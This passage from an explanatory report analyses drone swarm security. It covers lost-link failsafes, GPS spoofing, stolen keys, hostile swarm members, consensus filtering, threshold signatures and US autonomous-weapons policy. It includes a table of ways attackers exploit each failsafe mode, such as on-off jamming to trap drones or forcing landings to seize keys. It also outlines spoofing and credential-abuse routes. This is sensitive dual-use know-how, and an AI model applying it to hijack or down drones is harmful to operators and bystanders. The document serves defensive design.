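| Nokia | Bounced | 34 of 209 (16.3%) | 2.8% |
| Software | Bounced | 25 of 126 (19.8%) | 0.1% |

The drone and the ground station stayed connected throughout. On the software network, up to a fifth of the commands were lost, while an operator relying on the probes would have seen an almost perfect link. The percentages are uncertain because the number of commands was small, but the difference in loss between commands and probes is too large to be due to chance.

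A drone might not start its lost-link procedure in these conditions either. If it waits for five missed heartbeats in a row and 20% of heartbeats are lost at random, the chance that any given five in a row are all lost is about 1 in 3,000. A ground station should therefore track which commands the drone has confirmed, not just whether the drone is connected.

On the software network, the team stopped the direct attack by moving the attacker's device to a separate part of the network, and stopped the bounced attack by filtering traffic. Neither measure noticeably delayed commands. They didn't test these defences on the Nokia core.

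In the handover experiment, the attacker had access to the internal controls of the software network's core and never touched the drone's traffic. The attacker used two flaws, which the core's developers have since fixed, to crash the directory that the core's programs use to find one another and then the program that manages connections. The directory was down for up to 395 seconds at a time.

The drone lost its connection only when it moved from one base station to another. A working core restores the connection after a short interruption, but this one couldn't. The heartbeats stopped, so the drone entered its lost-link procedure and abandoned the mission. Limiting access to the core's programs and making them authenticate to one another reduced the risk, but encrypting the traffic with IPsec didn't.

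The drone was again simulated by a program, with a simple timer in place of a real autopilot. The team doesn't claim that Nokia's core has the same flaws, but the experiment shows that a connection can look healthy until the drone has to change base stations, which it will do repeatedly on a long flight.

### Lost-link procedures

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists ordinary reasons why a drone may stop receiving heartbeats, including a switched-off ground station, a drone out of range and a loose wire. The autopilot cannot distinguish these from jamming, or from a missed key change that makes the drone reject the station's heartbeats, so the builder has to choose one response for all of them.

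PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lets the builder set how long the drone waits after losing the link, and whether it then holds its position, returns, lands, stops its motors, ends the flight or takes no action. ArduPilot offers similar options and can also make the drone retrace its path. The forum post *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter* describes settings that let an automatic mission or a landing continue.

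| Procedure | When it makes sense | How an attacker can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The interruption is likely to be short | Jam until the battery or fuel runs out |
| Return to the launch site | The drone knows its position and has enough power | Follow it to the crew, or mislead it with false satellite signals |
| Go back to the last good signal | The drone has probably flown out of range | Switch the jamming on and off to hold it in one area |
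| Land at once | The ground below is safe and under friendly control | Choose where it comes down, then take the drone and its keys |
| Continue the mission | The crew is unlikely to need to intervene | Block a recall or a correction |
| Stop the motors or end the flight | A crash is safer than flying on | Bring it down with a jammer alone |

The on-and-off method has worked in Ukraine, according to the officer in Laichter and Moroziuk's report. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal and resume their course when it returns. By switching the jamming on and off, his unit can keep a drone circling until its fuel runs out. For a time, the unit also used a false command that told a drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell. Authentication should have prevented the false-command attack, but not the on-and-off jamming.

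Jammers often block satellite navigation along with the operator link, and a drone that can't determine its position can't fly home. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* says that when several failures occur together, the autopilot takes the most severe of the actions configured for those failures. A drone may therefore land when its builder expected it to return.

A swarm needs a plan for all its drones together. If jamming reaches only 20 of 50 drones, those 20 may turn back through the paths of the rest. If all 50 return to one point, they need different heights or arrival times to avoid collisions. A sensible compromise for many swarms is to wait briefly, then fly at assigned heights to rally points away from the crew. This takes more planning than a single setting, and the drones still need to know their positions.

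### Drones that carry on alone

A drone that can navigate and finish its task by itself doesn't need the link a jammer attacks. This is the main argument for onboard autonomy, and the attacks on Kyiv support it. Beskrestnov says drones with autonomous guidance still get through both of the city's domes. An attack on 2 December killed at least nine people.

But Beskrestnov also says these drones now hit the city practically "at random", which is a strong counterargument. The drones survived the jamming, but nobody could redirect them or call them off. He doesn't explain how their guidance works, so it isn't clear how much of the randomness comes from poor technology and how much from planners who didn't care what the drones hit.

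The dispute is largely about what a drone should do when it receives no signal. A jammed drone can't determine whether its operators have no new orders or are trying to recall it. If it continues, a jammer can block the recall, but a drone that stops allows a jammer to end the mission. Better cryptography can't remove this choice because it can't get messages through a jammed link.

The danger of letting a drone carry on after it loses its link depends on the task. A survey drone will probably just finish photographing a field, while an armed one may strike after its operators have learned that there are civilians at the target. Requiring recent permission from a person seems much safer for irreversible actions, even though a jammer can then prevent them.

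Operators can also set limits before takeoff. For example, they might let a drone search a fixed area for 20 minutes without contact, then require it to leave. Jamming could still cut the mission short, but the operators would know when an unreachable drone was due to stop.

Drones in a swarm may still receive one another's signals after the ground link fails, so the builder has to decide whether a neighbour's signal counts as contact with the operators. It should count only if the neighbour passes on a recent message that the ground station signed. Otherwise, 50 drones could keep one another flying long after the operators had lost contact with all of them.

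Time and area limits work only if the drone knows the time and its position, and it often gets both from satellites.

### False satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Jamming leaves it without a position, while spoofing, the sending of false signals, makes it report a wrong position as if it were correct. The Independent's *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones as Russia’s jamming tech throws them off* (2026) puts the satellites about 20,000 km away. An expert told The Insider that their signals are so weak on arrival that an imitation only has to be slightly stronger. By the free-space formula, a signal from a transmitter 450 km away would arrive about 2,000 times as strong as one from a satellite radiating the same power.

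Suppose a drone is flying east along a planned line, and false signals slowly shift its measured position 1 km to the north. The autopilot corrects the apparent error by flying 1 km south. As in the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170, nobody has forged a command, but here the operator link still works. The drone's status reports have a valid tag but contain the false position, so the operators' map shows the drone on course.

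In 2026, stray Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered NATO countries on their way to targets in Russia. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power plant in March, and another struck an empty fuel depot in Latvia on 7 May. Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned soon afterwards. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four more strayed into Baltic airspace in one night in November.

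Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that a Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting the drones with false signals. Lithuania's foreign minister called the diversions deliberate. Livingstone (2026) also presents spoofing as the cause in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*. Russia has often denied accusations of electronic interference.

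The technical evidence is weaker than these statements suggest. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports a Lithuanian regulator's estimate that Russia's spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad increased from three in early 2025 to 36, with a range of up to 450 km. The regulator didn't say how that range was measured. Because the Earth is curved, a receiver 450 km from a 100-metre mast has to be about 10 km up to have a line of sight to it. The figure therefore fits airliners better than low-flying drones, although Russia may have other transmitters closer to the drones' routes.

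Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister counted 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones falling on Estonian territory. He said the two possible causes were mistakes in setting the routes and the effects of Russian air defences, including electronic interference. Thousands of drones attacked targets near Estonia in the same period. The small share that entered Estonia looks more like a side effect of jamming and spoofing than a systematic effort to steer drones there, though a few could have been diverted deliberately.

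A drone can check its satellite position against its motion sensors, a camera view of the ground or its measured distances to other drones in the swarm. Motion sensors drift over time, cameras work poorly in darkness and cloud, and distances between drones don't help if false signals shift the whole swarm together. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their navigation data, which makes the signals harder to forge, but an attacker may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

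## How much control one compromise hands over, and how to limit it

A stolen key works until the drones stop accepting it, whereas jamming ends when the jammer stops transmitting or the drone flies out of range. Some keys work on the whole swarm. Suppose each of 50 drones has its own private key and certificate, the swarm shares a group key for position reports, and one ground station signs the commands.

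| What the attacker has | What they can do with it | Drones affected | How the operators recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session key between the ground station and drone 17 | Read that session and forge messages in it | 1 | End the session and do a new handshake |
| Drone 17's private key | Pose as drone 17 and send false reports | 1 directly, but the other 49 may act on the reports | Revoke its certificate and remove it from the group |
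| Group key | Read all group traffic and forge any message that only this key protects | 50 | Send each trusted drone a new key under a separate secret |
| Ground station | Give any command that the station may give | 50 | Revoke the station's credentials and switch to a spare that the drones already trust |
| Certificate authority's signing key | Create false drones and ground stations, and revoke real ones | 50, plus any other swarm that trusts the authority | Install a new authority's public key on every drone, then issue new certificates |

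The worst case is an attacker stealing the authority's signing key, because the operators can't fix it by revoking certificates. The attacker can sign revocation lists too, and the drones can't distinguish them from genuine ones. If the drones carry a second authority's public key from the start, the operators can switch to that authority, as long as they stored its private key separately.

The damage stays this limited only if each drone and station has its own credentials. If they share one PX4 signing key, the loss of one drone can expose them all. *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication* (2026) offers a simple measure of containment. With one shared key, it is 1 while every drone is safe and drops to 0 as soon as an attacker compromises one. With separate keys, it is:

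containment = 1 − (compromised drones / all drones)

One compromised drone out of 50 gives 0.98. This is probably too optimistic, because it counts only the identities an attacker can forge, not the drones that act on messages from a compromised neighbour.

### From one drone to the ground station

An attacker who has compromised only one drone may be able to use it to reach the ground station. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks, who infects one drone and uses it to compromise other drones or the station. The other drones and the station already trust the infected drone to some extent and exchange messages with it.

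The station has to read every status report it receives. If the program that reads them has a flaw, a malformed report might let the attacker run their own code on the station. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, because the infected drone encrypts and signs the report correctly. Laskov's post, a short recommendation, shows that this attack is plausible but gives no success rates.

Operators can limit the damage by running the program that reads reports separately from the one that signs commands. A separate signing device also helps if it shows a person each command before signing, since otherwise it would sign whatever the infected computer sent it.

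### A drone that passes every check

A hostile member is a drone that holds valid keys but serves the attacker. Someone may have captured it and sent it back, or broken into its software in flight. *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication* sets out the problem clearly in its rule for accepting a message:

accept = identity × integrity × freshness × sequence × key period × trust × policy

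Each factor is 1 if the message passes that check and 0 if it fails, so one failure rejects the message. A hostile member easily passes the first five checks because it uses its real name, computes correct tags, and numbers and dates its messages properly. Only the last two checks, which depend on how the drone has behaved and what it is asking for, could stop it.

Wang and colleagues propose using test tasks to judge how drones behave. The swarm's manager mixes these with real tasks and measures how long each drone takes and how accurately it flies. They expect a hostile drone to perform worse because it is saving energy for a later attack. After each test, the manager updates its estimate of the drone, then accepts it, rejects it or asks its neighbours for their own assessments.

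A single test is weak evidence when few drones are hostile. Suppose one drone in 50 is hostile, and hostile drones are slow in 60% of tests but honest ones in only 10%. After one slow result, the chance that a drone is hostile is 11%. After three in a row, it is about 82% if the results are independent. But an honest drone with a worn motor may be slow every time, and a hostile one that does its tasks well will pass.

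Trust scores may also let an attacker without any key get an honest drone excluded. This could happen if an outsider replays drone 17's old messages and the swarm blames drone 17. In the blockchain paper's scoring system, a replay alert adds 0.20 to a drone's tamper score and a spoofing alert adds 0.25. With a perfect link, both alerts together reduce the drone's trust from 1 to 0.55. The designers chose these weights rather than deriving them from data.

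### Ignoring the most extreme values

Drones can also use decision rules that tolerate some false reports. Suppose five drones need to agree on an altitude. Four honest ones report 100, 101, 102 and 103 metres, and a hostile one reports 500. The plain average is 181.2 metres, so one false report would raise the whole group by about 80 metres.

An algorithm called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) avoids this. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues published an influential analysis of it in 2013. The designer chooses F, the number of hostile members to withstand, and each drone repeats these steps:

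1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the F highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F lowest of the values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F = 1, the drone at 102 metres discards 500 and 100. It averages 101, 102 and 103, and gets 102. The drones at 101 and 103 also get 102, and the one at 100 gets 101.5. After a few more rounds, all four are very close to 102 metres. The average of their starting values was 101.5, so the hostile member still had a small effect. W-MSR guarantees that the result stays within the range of the honest drones' starting values, but not that it equals their average.

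This works only if the drones have enough links between them. If up to F hostile members each send the same value to all their neighbours, the network must be "(F+1, F+1)-robust". This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one of these must be true:

- Every drone in one group has at least F+1 neighbours outside that group.
- Every drone in the other group has at least F+1 neighbours outside that group.
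- Across both groups, at least F+1 drones have at least F+1 neighbours outside their own group.

Five drones that all hear one another meet this condition for F = 1. Suppose a swarm of 50 flies as two groups of 25, one at 100 metres and the other at 120. Each drone hears every drone in its own group but only one in the other. With F = 1, every drone discards the single value it hears from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even with 25 links between them and no attacker.

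If F is too low, false values can get through. When two hostile members report 500 metres and F is 1, the drone at 102 discards only one of the false values and gets 201.5. A larger F requires more links, which a moving swarm may not be able to keep. In 2017, Saulnier and colleagues simulated robot teams that managed their own links to stay above the necessary threshold. The honest robots could then agree on a direction despite hostile ones.

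Filtering suits values that should be similar across the swarm. It works badly for a warning that only one drone can give, such as a report of an obstacle in front of it, because the others would discard the warning as an extreme value. It also can't help when the swarm's rule is to follow an extreme value, as in the 2015 swarm, where the highest drone led.

### Shared ledgers

A blockchain, or ledger, is a record that many computers keep together. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, and the members have to agree before they add another. This lets a swarm record which members have joined and which keys it has revoked without relying on a single station.

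The best physical test so far used wheeled robots rather than drones. In 2023, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo reported experiments in which up to 24 robots worked together to estimate a feature of their surroundings. A robot had to spend tokens to submit an estimate and lost them if the estimate was too far from the others. Hostile robots therefore ran out of tokens and lost their influence. The experiments show that small robots can run a ledger, but radio communication is much easier on a laboratory floor than in a fast-moving swarm under jamming.

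*Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication* proposes keeping ordinary flight messages off the ledger and recording only events such as a new member, a revoked key or a software change. If the swarm sends 100 messages a second and records 1% of them, the ledger gets one entry a second instead of 100. The paper gets this hundredfold reduction from simple arithmetic and doesn't test a ledger in flight.

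Ledgers of this type tolerate hostile members as long as they make up less than a third of the group, so a swarm of 50 can tolerate up to 16. In the standard design, one decision takes 4,900 messages if the drones send each one individually, or about 100 if they can broadcast. Each decision also needs 34 drones to take part, so if a hill blocks radio contact between two halves of the swarm, neither half can revoke a captured drone's key. A ledger can prove that drone 17 reported 500 metres, but not that the report was true.

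### Limits on valid commands

A drone can refuse a command because of its content, even if the command is correctly signed. The research software behind the blockchain paper already does this. Before accepting a remote command, it checks the message's age, the sender's trust score, the geofence (a boundary the drone must not cross), no-fly restrictions, the battery, and how uncertain the drone's position estimate is. It also checks whether the command fits what the rest of the swarm is doing.

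For a swarm, the most useful limits are probably on how many drones one credential can command and for how long. A station that can send 50 drones on 20-minute missions controls 1,000 drone-minutes of flight with a single order. If its credential covers only ten drones and each order expires after five minutes, a single order controls 50 drone-minutes. Operators must then renew their orders every five minutes, which they can't do if someone is jamming the link.

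The drone itself has to enforce these limits, and the station they apply to must not be able to change them. MAVLink lets a ground station upload a new geofence, so an attacker who controls the station could widen the fence and then send the drone past the original boundary. The builder can lock the fence during flight or require a second person's signature to change it.

Emergency commands are hard to limit. The blockchain paper suggests a separate rule for emergency landings, because rejecting a genuine one could be worse than accepting an ordinary command by mistake. But if "land now" bypasses the limits, one stolen credential can force the whole swarm to land. One option is to let a single operator order drones to leave along a route fixed before takeoff, but require more approval to land them anywhere else.

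### When valid commands have unsafe results

Command limits also rely on the autopilot to carry them out correctly. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. In these cases the software accepts a command and then does something the operator didn't intend, without crashing.

| What the operator does | What the drone may do |
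|---|---|
| Uploads a new no-fly zone across a mission that is already loaded | Fly into the zone, because PX4 doesn't reliably recheck the mission |
| Pauses a mission | Show that it is holding its position while it flies on to the next waypoint |
| Moves the home position into a no-fly zone, then orders a return | Fly into the no-fly zone |
| Sends it through a narrow gap between two no-fly zones | Go back and forth between them, because each escape manoeuvre takes it into the other zone |
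| Changes the home altitude during a mission | Stay near a waypoint that it never counts as reached |

The failed pause is the most worrying of these for loss of control, because an operator who checks only the flight mode would think the drone had stopped. A timing error causes the failure by leaving two parts of PX4 with different information. No attacker is involved, and authentication can't help because the command is genuine.

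An attacker might also use such flaws to get around limits on what a stolen credential permits. For example, an attacker whose credential allows changing the home position but not steering could still send a drone into a no-fly zone the next time it returns home. Liang and colleagues don't test this, but it follows from the behaviour they describe.

Three AI agents found the flaws. One read the code and suggested possible flaws, another wrote tests for a flight simulator, and the third checked the flight logs. The agents suggested 428 possible flaws, of which 235 needed hardware that the simulator didn't have. Of the other 193, the agents reported 147 as likely flaws. Human experts rejected 40 of those and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105.

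Of the 105 confirmed flaws, 57 involve poor handling of inputs, such as accepting a geofence with a negative radius, and only eight are failures to enforce a safeguard. Not all of them could therefore crash a drone, and simulation can't show how often these problems occur in real flights. But attackers can use AI agents to search the same public code, so builders have good reason to fix the flaws quickly.

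### Commands that need several approvers

A threshold signature prevents one person or computer from giving an order alone. Several approvers each hold a share of the signing key, and a minimum number of them must take part to produce a valid signature.

The method is based on secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Three approvers get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret f(0) = 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every possible value of f(0) fits some line through that point.

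If the approvers rebuilt the key each time they signed, an attacker could steal it at that moment. Threshold signatures avoid this by combining partial signatures instead. Leaving out some safeguards, approver i computes:

z_i = r_i + h × λ_i × d_i

Here d_i is the approver's share of the key, r_i is a fresh random number, h is a hash that depends on the command, and λ_i is a public weight. The z_i values add up to the same value that signing with the whole key would give, but nobody ever has the whole key.

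FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold) is the best-known design of this kind. According to its specification from the Internet Research Task Force, signing takes two rounds. The approvers first commit to their random numbers, then send their partial signatures. Some versions produce signatures that any program for Ed25519, a common signature method, can check, so a drone that already checks Ed25519 signatures would need no new cryptography.

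Rochford and colleagues, who also timed MLS, compared several threshold signature programs in groups of 5 to 100. *A Shoup-Aligned Post-Finalization Single-Round Threshold Schnorr Prototype for UAV Swarms* (2026) presents SRTS, a newer scheme that does more work in advance so that signing takes only one round, and compares it with FROST in a group of 100 where 51 have to sign.

| Test | What it measured | Time |
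|---|---|---|
| Rochford and colleagues | FROST signing, Zcash Foundation's program, group of 100 | 28.9 milliseconds |
| Rochford and colleagues | FROST signing, Bank of Italy's program, group of 100 | 291 milliseconds |
| Rochford and colleagues | Creating the shared key without a central dealer, Zcash program, group of 100 | 24.4 seconds in one test, over 31 in another |
| SRTS paper | FROST, 51 of 100 signers | 12.0 milliseconds of computing, 2.29 seconds on a modelled satellite link |
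| SRTS paper | SRTS, 51 of 100 signers | 7.8 milliseconds of computing, 1.68 seconds on a modelled satellite link |

Sending the messages takes far longer than computing the signature. A drone flying at 18 metres per second covers about 41 metres while it waits for a FROST signature over the modelled satellite link, and about 30 metres with SRTS. Either delay would be too long for steering but acceptable for assigning a new mission. If people read the command before approving it, their reading time will probably be the largest delay.

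Poor networks affect FROST, which needs two signing rounds, more than BLS, which needs only one but checks signatures more slowly. On the worst network that Rochford and colleagues simulated, with delays of about 120 milliseconds and 5% of messages lost, performance in a group of 40 fell by 76% with FROST and 10% with BLS. These results are rough, because the team used an AI coding assistant that handled lost messages inconsistently across tests, and had to leave out two of its four network tests. Each figure also includes the slow creation of a new key, which a swarm wouldn't repeat for every command. When the team reused one key for 400 signatures on a better network, doubling the group from 20 to 40 added only 15% to the time per signature.

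A trusted dealer can create and distribute the key shares almost 200 times faster than the group can. However, the dealer's computer briefly holds the whole key, so an attacker who controls it can keep a copy. For a swarm that gets its keys at base, an offline dealer seems a reasonable choice.

SRTS saves time during signing but requires lengthy preparation. The prototype needed 57.8 seconds to prepare material for 34 signatures. It also relies on another system to order the commands and certify that order beforehand. When SRTS had to produce the certificate itself, computation took 2.34 seconds instead of 7.8 milliseconds. Signers must also never use the same prepared material for two commands, because anyone could then calculate the signing key from the two signatures. A drone could reuse material if it lost power and, with it, the record of what it had already used.

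### How many approvers to require

Requiring more approvers makes a false command harder to produce, but it can also make a genuine one impossible. Suppose three people can each approve commands. Each is reachable 90% of the time, and an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each one. If all these events are independent:

| Approvals needed | Operators can't give the command | Attacker can give the command |
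|---|---|---|
| One particular person | 10% | 5% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All 3 | 27% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three people protects better than relying on one, against both compromise and loss of contact. But this assumes that the three fail independently, which is probably optimistic. One flaw may let an attacker compromise all three if they use the same ground station software, and one jammer may cut them all off.

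The drones could also approve commands. Rochford and colleagues tested approval thresholds of 33% and 66%, and suggest the higher one for decisions that put lives or the mission at risk. In a swarm of 50, about 17 or 33 drones would have to approve. If jamming cuts off half of the swarm, the remaining 25 can meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Automatic approval by drones also adds less protection than approval by people, because a deceptive command that gets past one drone may well get past the rest.

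If a command gets too few approvals, it has no valid signature and the drones continue what they were doing. This is safe when the command is to attack or change keys, but dangerous when it is to stop. It is sensible to let one operator stop or recall drones, but require two to approve anything that gives the drones more freedom, such as a larger operating area or a new signing key. An attacker with one stolen credential could then end the mission but not redirect it.

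### The argument that a swarm could be lost all at once

The case for worrying about a single compromise has four premises:

1. Drones obey whoever passes their checks.
2. One credential may command many drones.
3. Autonomy turns a brief order into a long action.
4. The owners may not regain control in time.

If all four are true, someone who gets one credential for a few seconds could cause harm with a whole swarm for much longer.

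The first premise is well supported, because an autopilot can identify a sender only through the checks it runs. Command limits weaken the premise, because the drone then obeys only some of a valid sender's commands.

The second premise, that one compromise gives an attacker the whole swarm, depends on the design. It was true of the 2015 swarm, where one broadcast could command all the drones, and it is true of any swarm that shares one signing key. Using separate credentials that each cover a few drones would make it mostly false, and is probably the easiest way to weaken the whole argument.

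The third is true of any drone that can fly a stored mission. An attacker needs the link only long enough to upload a mission. A drone flying at 18 metres per second can then travel 21.6 km in 20 minutes without any further communication.

The fourth depends on how well the operators have prepared. If the swarm shares one PX4 signing key, the operators can't replace it during the flight, but they can still send their own commands unless the attacker jams the link after uploading the mission. A lost-link procedure that ends the mission would help if the link is jammed, but only if the attacker couldn't change the lost-link setting first.

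Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, made a broader version of this argument in his 2016 report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He considered how much damage an autonomous weapon could do before people regained control of it. He listed hacking among the possible causes, along with software errors and unexpected surroundings, and warned that the same failure could affect many identical weapons at once. A person who has to approve each attack can notice a failure and stop. Scharre was writing about weapons that choose their own targets, so his worst cases don't apply to a swarm that photographs fields, but identical drones in such a swarm could still share a failure.

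The argument shows what could happen but not how likely it is. Police and armies have publicly reported takeovers, but none clearly involved a whole coordinated swarm.

### Reasons to doubt it

Jamming is probably much more common than takeover, because a jammer needs neither a key nor a software flaw, although armies and police publish too little to compare the numbers. Many operators therefore have good reason to prepare for jamming first. But a takeover is still just as harmful when it happens, and jamming can itself cause a loss of control, as it did when 46 drones fell at the show in Hong Kong.

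Stolen keys matter less on cheap, short-lived drones if each drone has its own key that expires with the mission. An attack drone may fly for only a few minutes and then destroy itself, along with its keys, and any key recovered from the wreckage would be useless. But if the whole fleet uses one key for months, each lost drone gives the enemy another chance to find it. The ground station and the certificate authority also outlast the drones, so keys stolen from them can still matter.

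The third objection is that nobody can hijack a drone by radio if it doesn't take orders by radio. Rochford and colleagues note that fibre-optic links in Ukraine remove this route of attack, and a drone that ignores all messages after launch removes it too. The objection is correct about forged radio commands, but an attacker may still reach the drone through its ground station or a software update before takeoff, or mislead it with false satellite signals. The owners of a drone that ignores all messages also can't control it after launch.

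### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area their commanders and operators intended. If they can't, they must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement.

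The directive also requires cybersecurity and tamper protection that match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The 2012 version referred to losing control of the system to such parties. The new wording is broader because an attacker can interfere with a weapon without controlling it. By this standard, a credential that commands 50 armed drones should have stronger protection than one that commands a single drone, but the directive does not limit how many drones one credential may command, and it leaves technical details to other documents.

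Testing has to include adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department has to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

Scharre (2023) notes that the revised directive added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to understand and audit the technology. He connects this to deep learning, whose decisions are often hard to explain. The requirement would also help with the failed pause in PX4, where the flight mode on the operator's screen didn't match what the drone was doing.

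The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the Pentagon's definitions, while people disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition determines which swarms need senior approval.

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed drones. CNSSP-28, a policy from the US Committee on National Security Systems, is more relevant to those that serve national security. Liu and Burmester say it covers unmanned autonomous systems in all physical environments, and they make compliance with it the security goal for swarms of underwater drones. Their project summary doesn't list the policy's requirements, so it doesn't show whether the policy limits what one stolen credential can do. Neither document would normally cover a company that inspects bridges with 50 drones.
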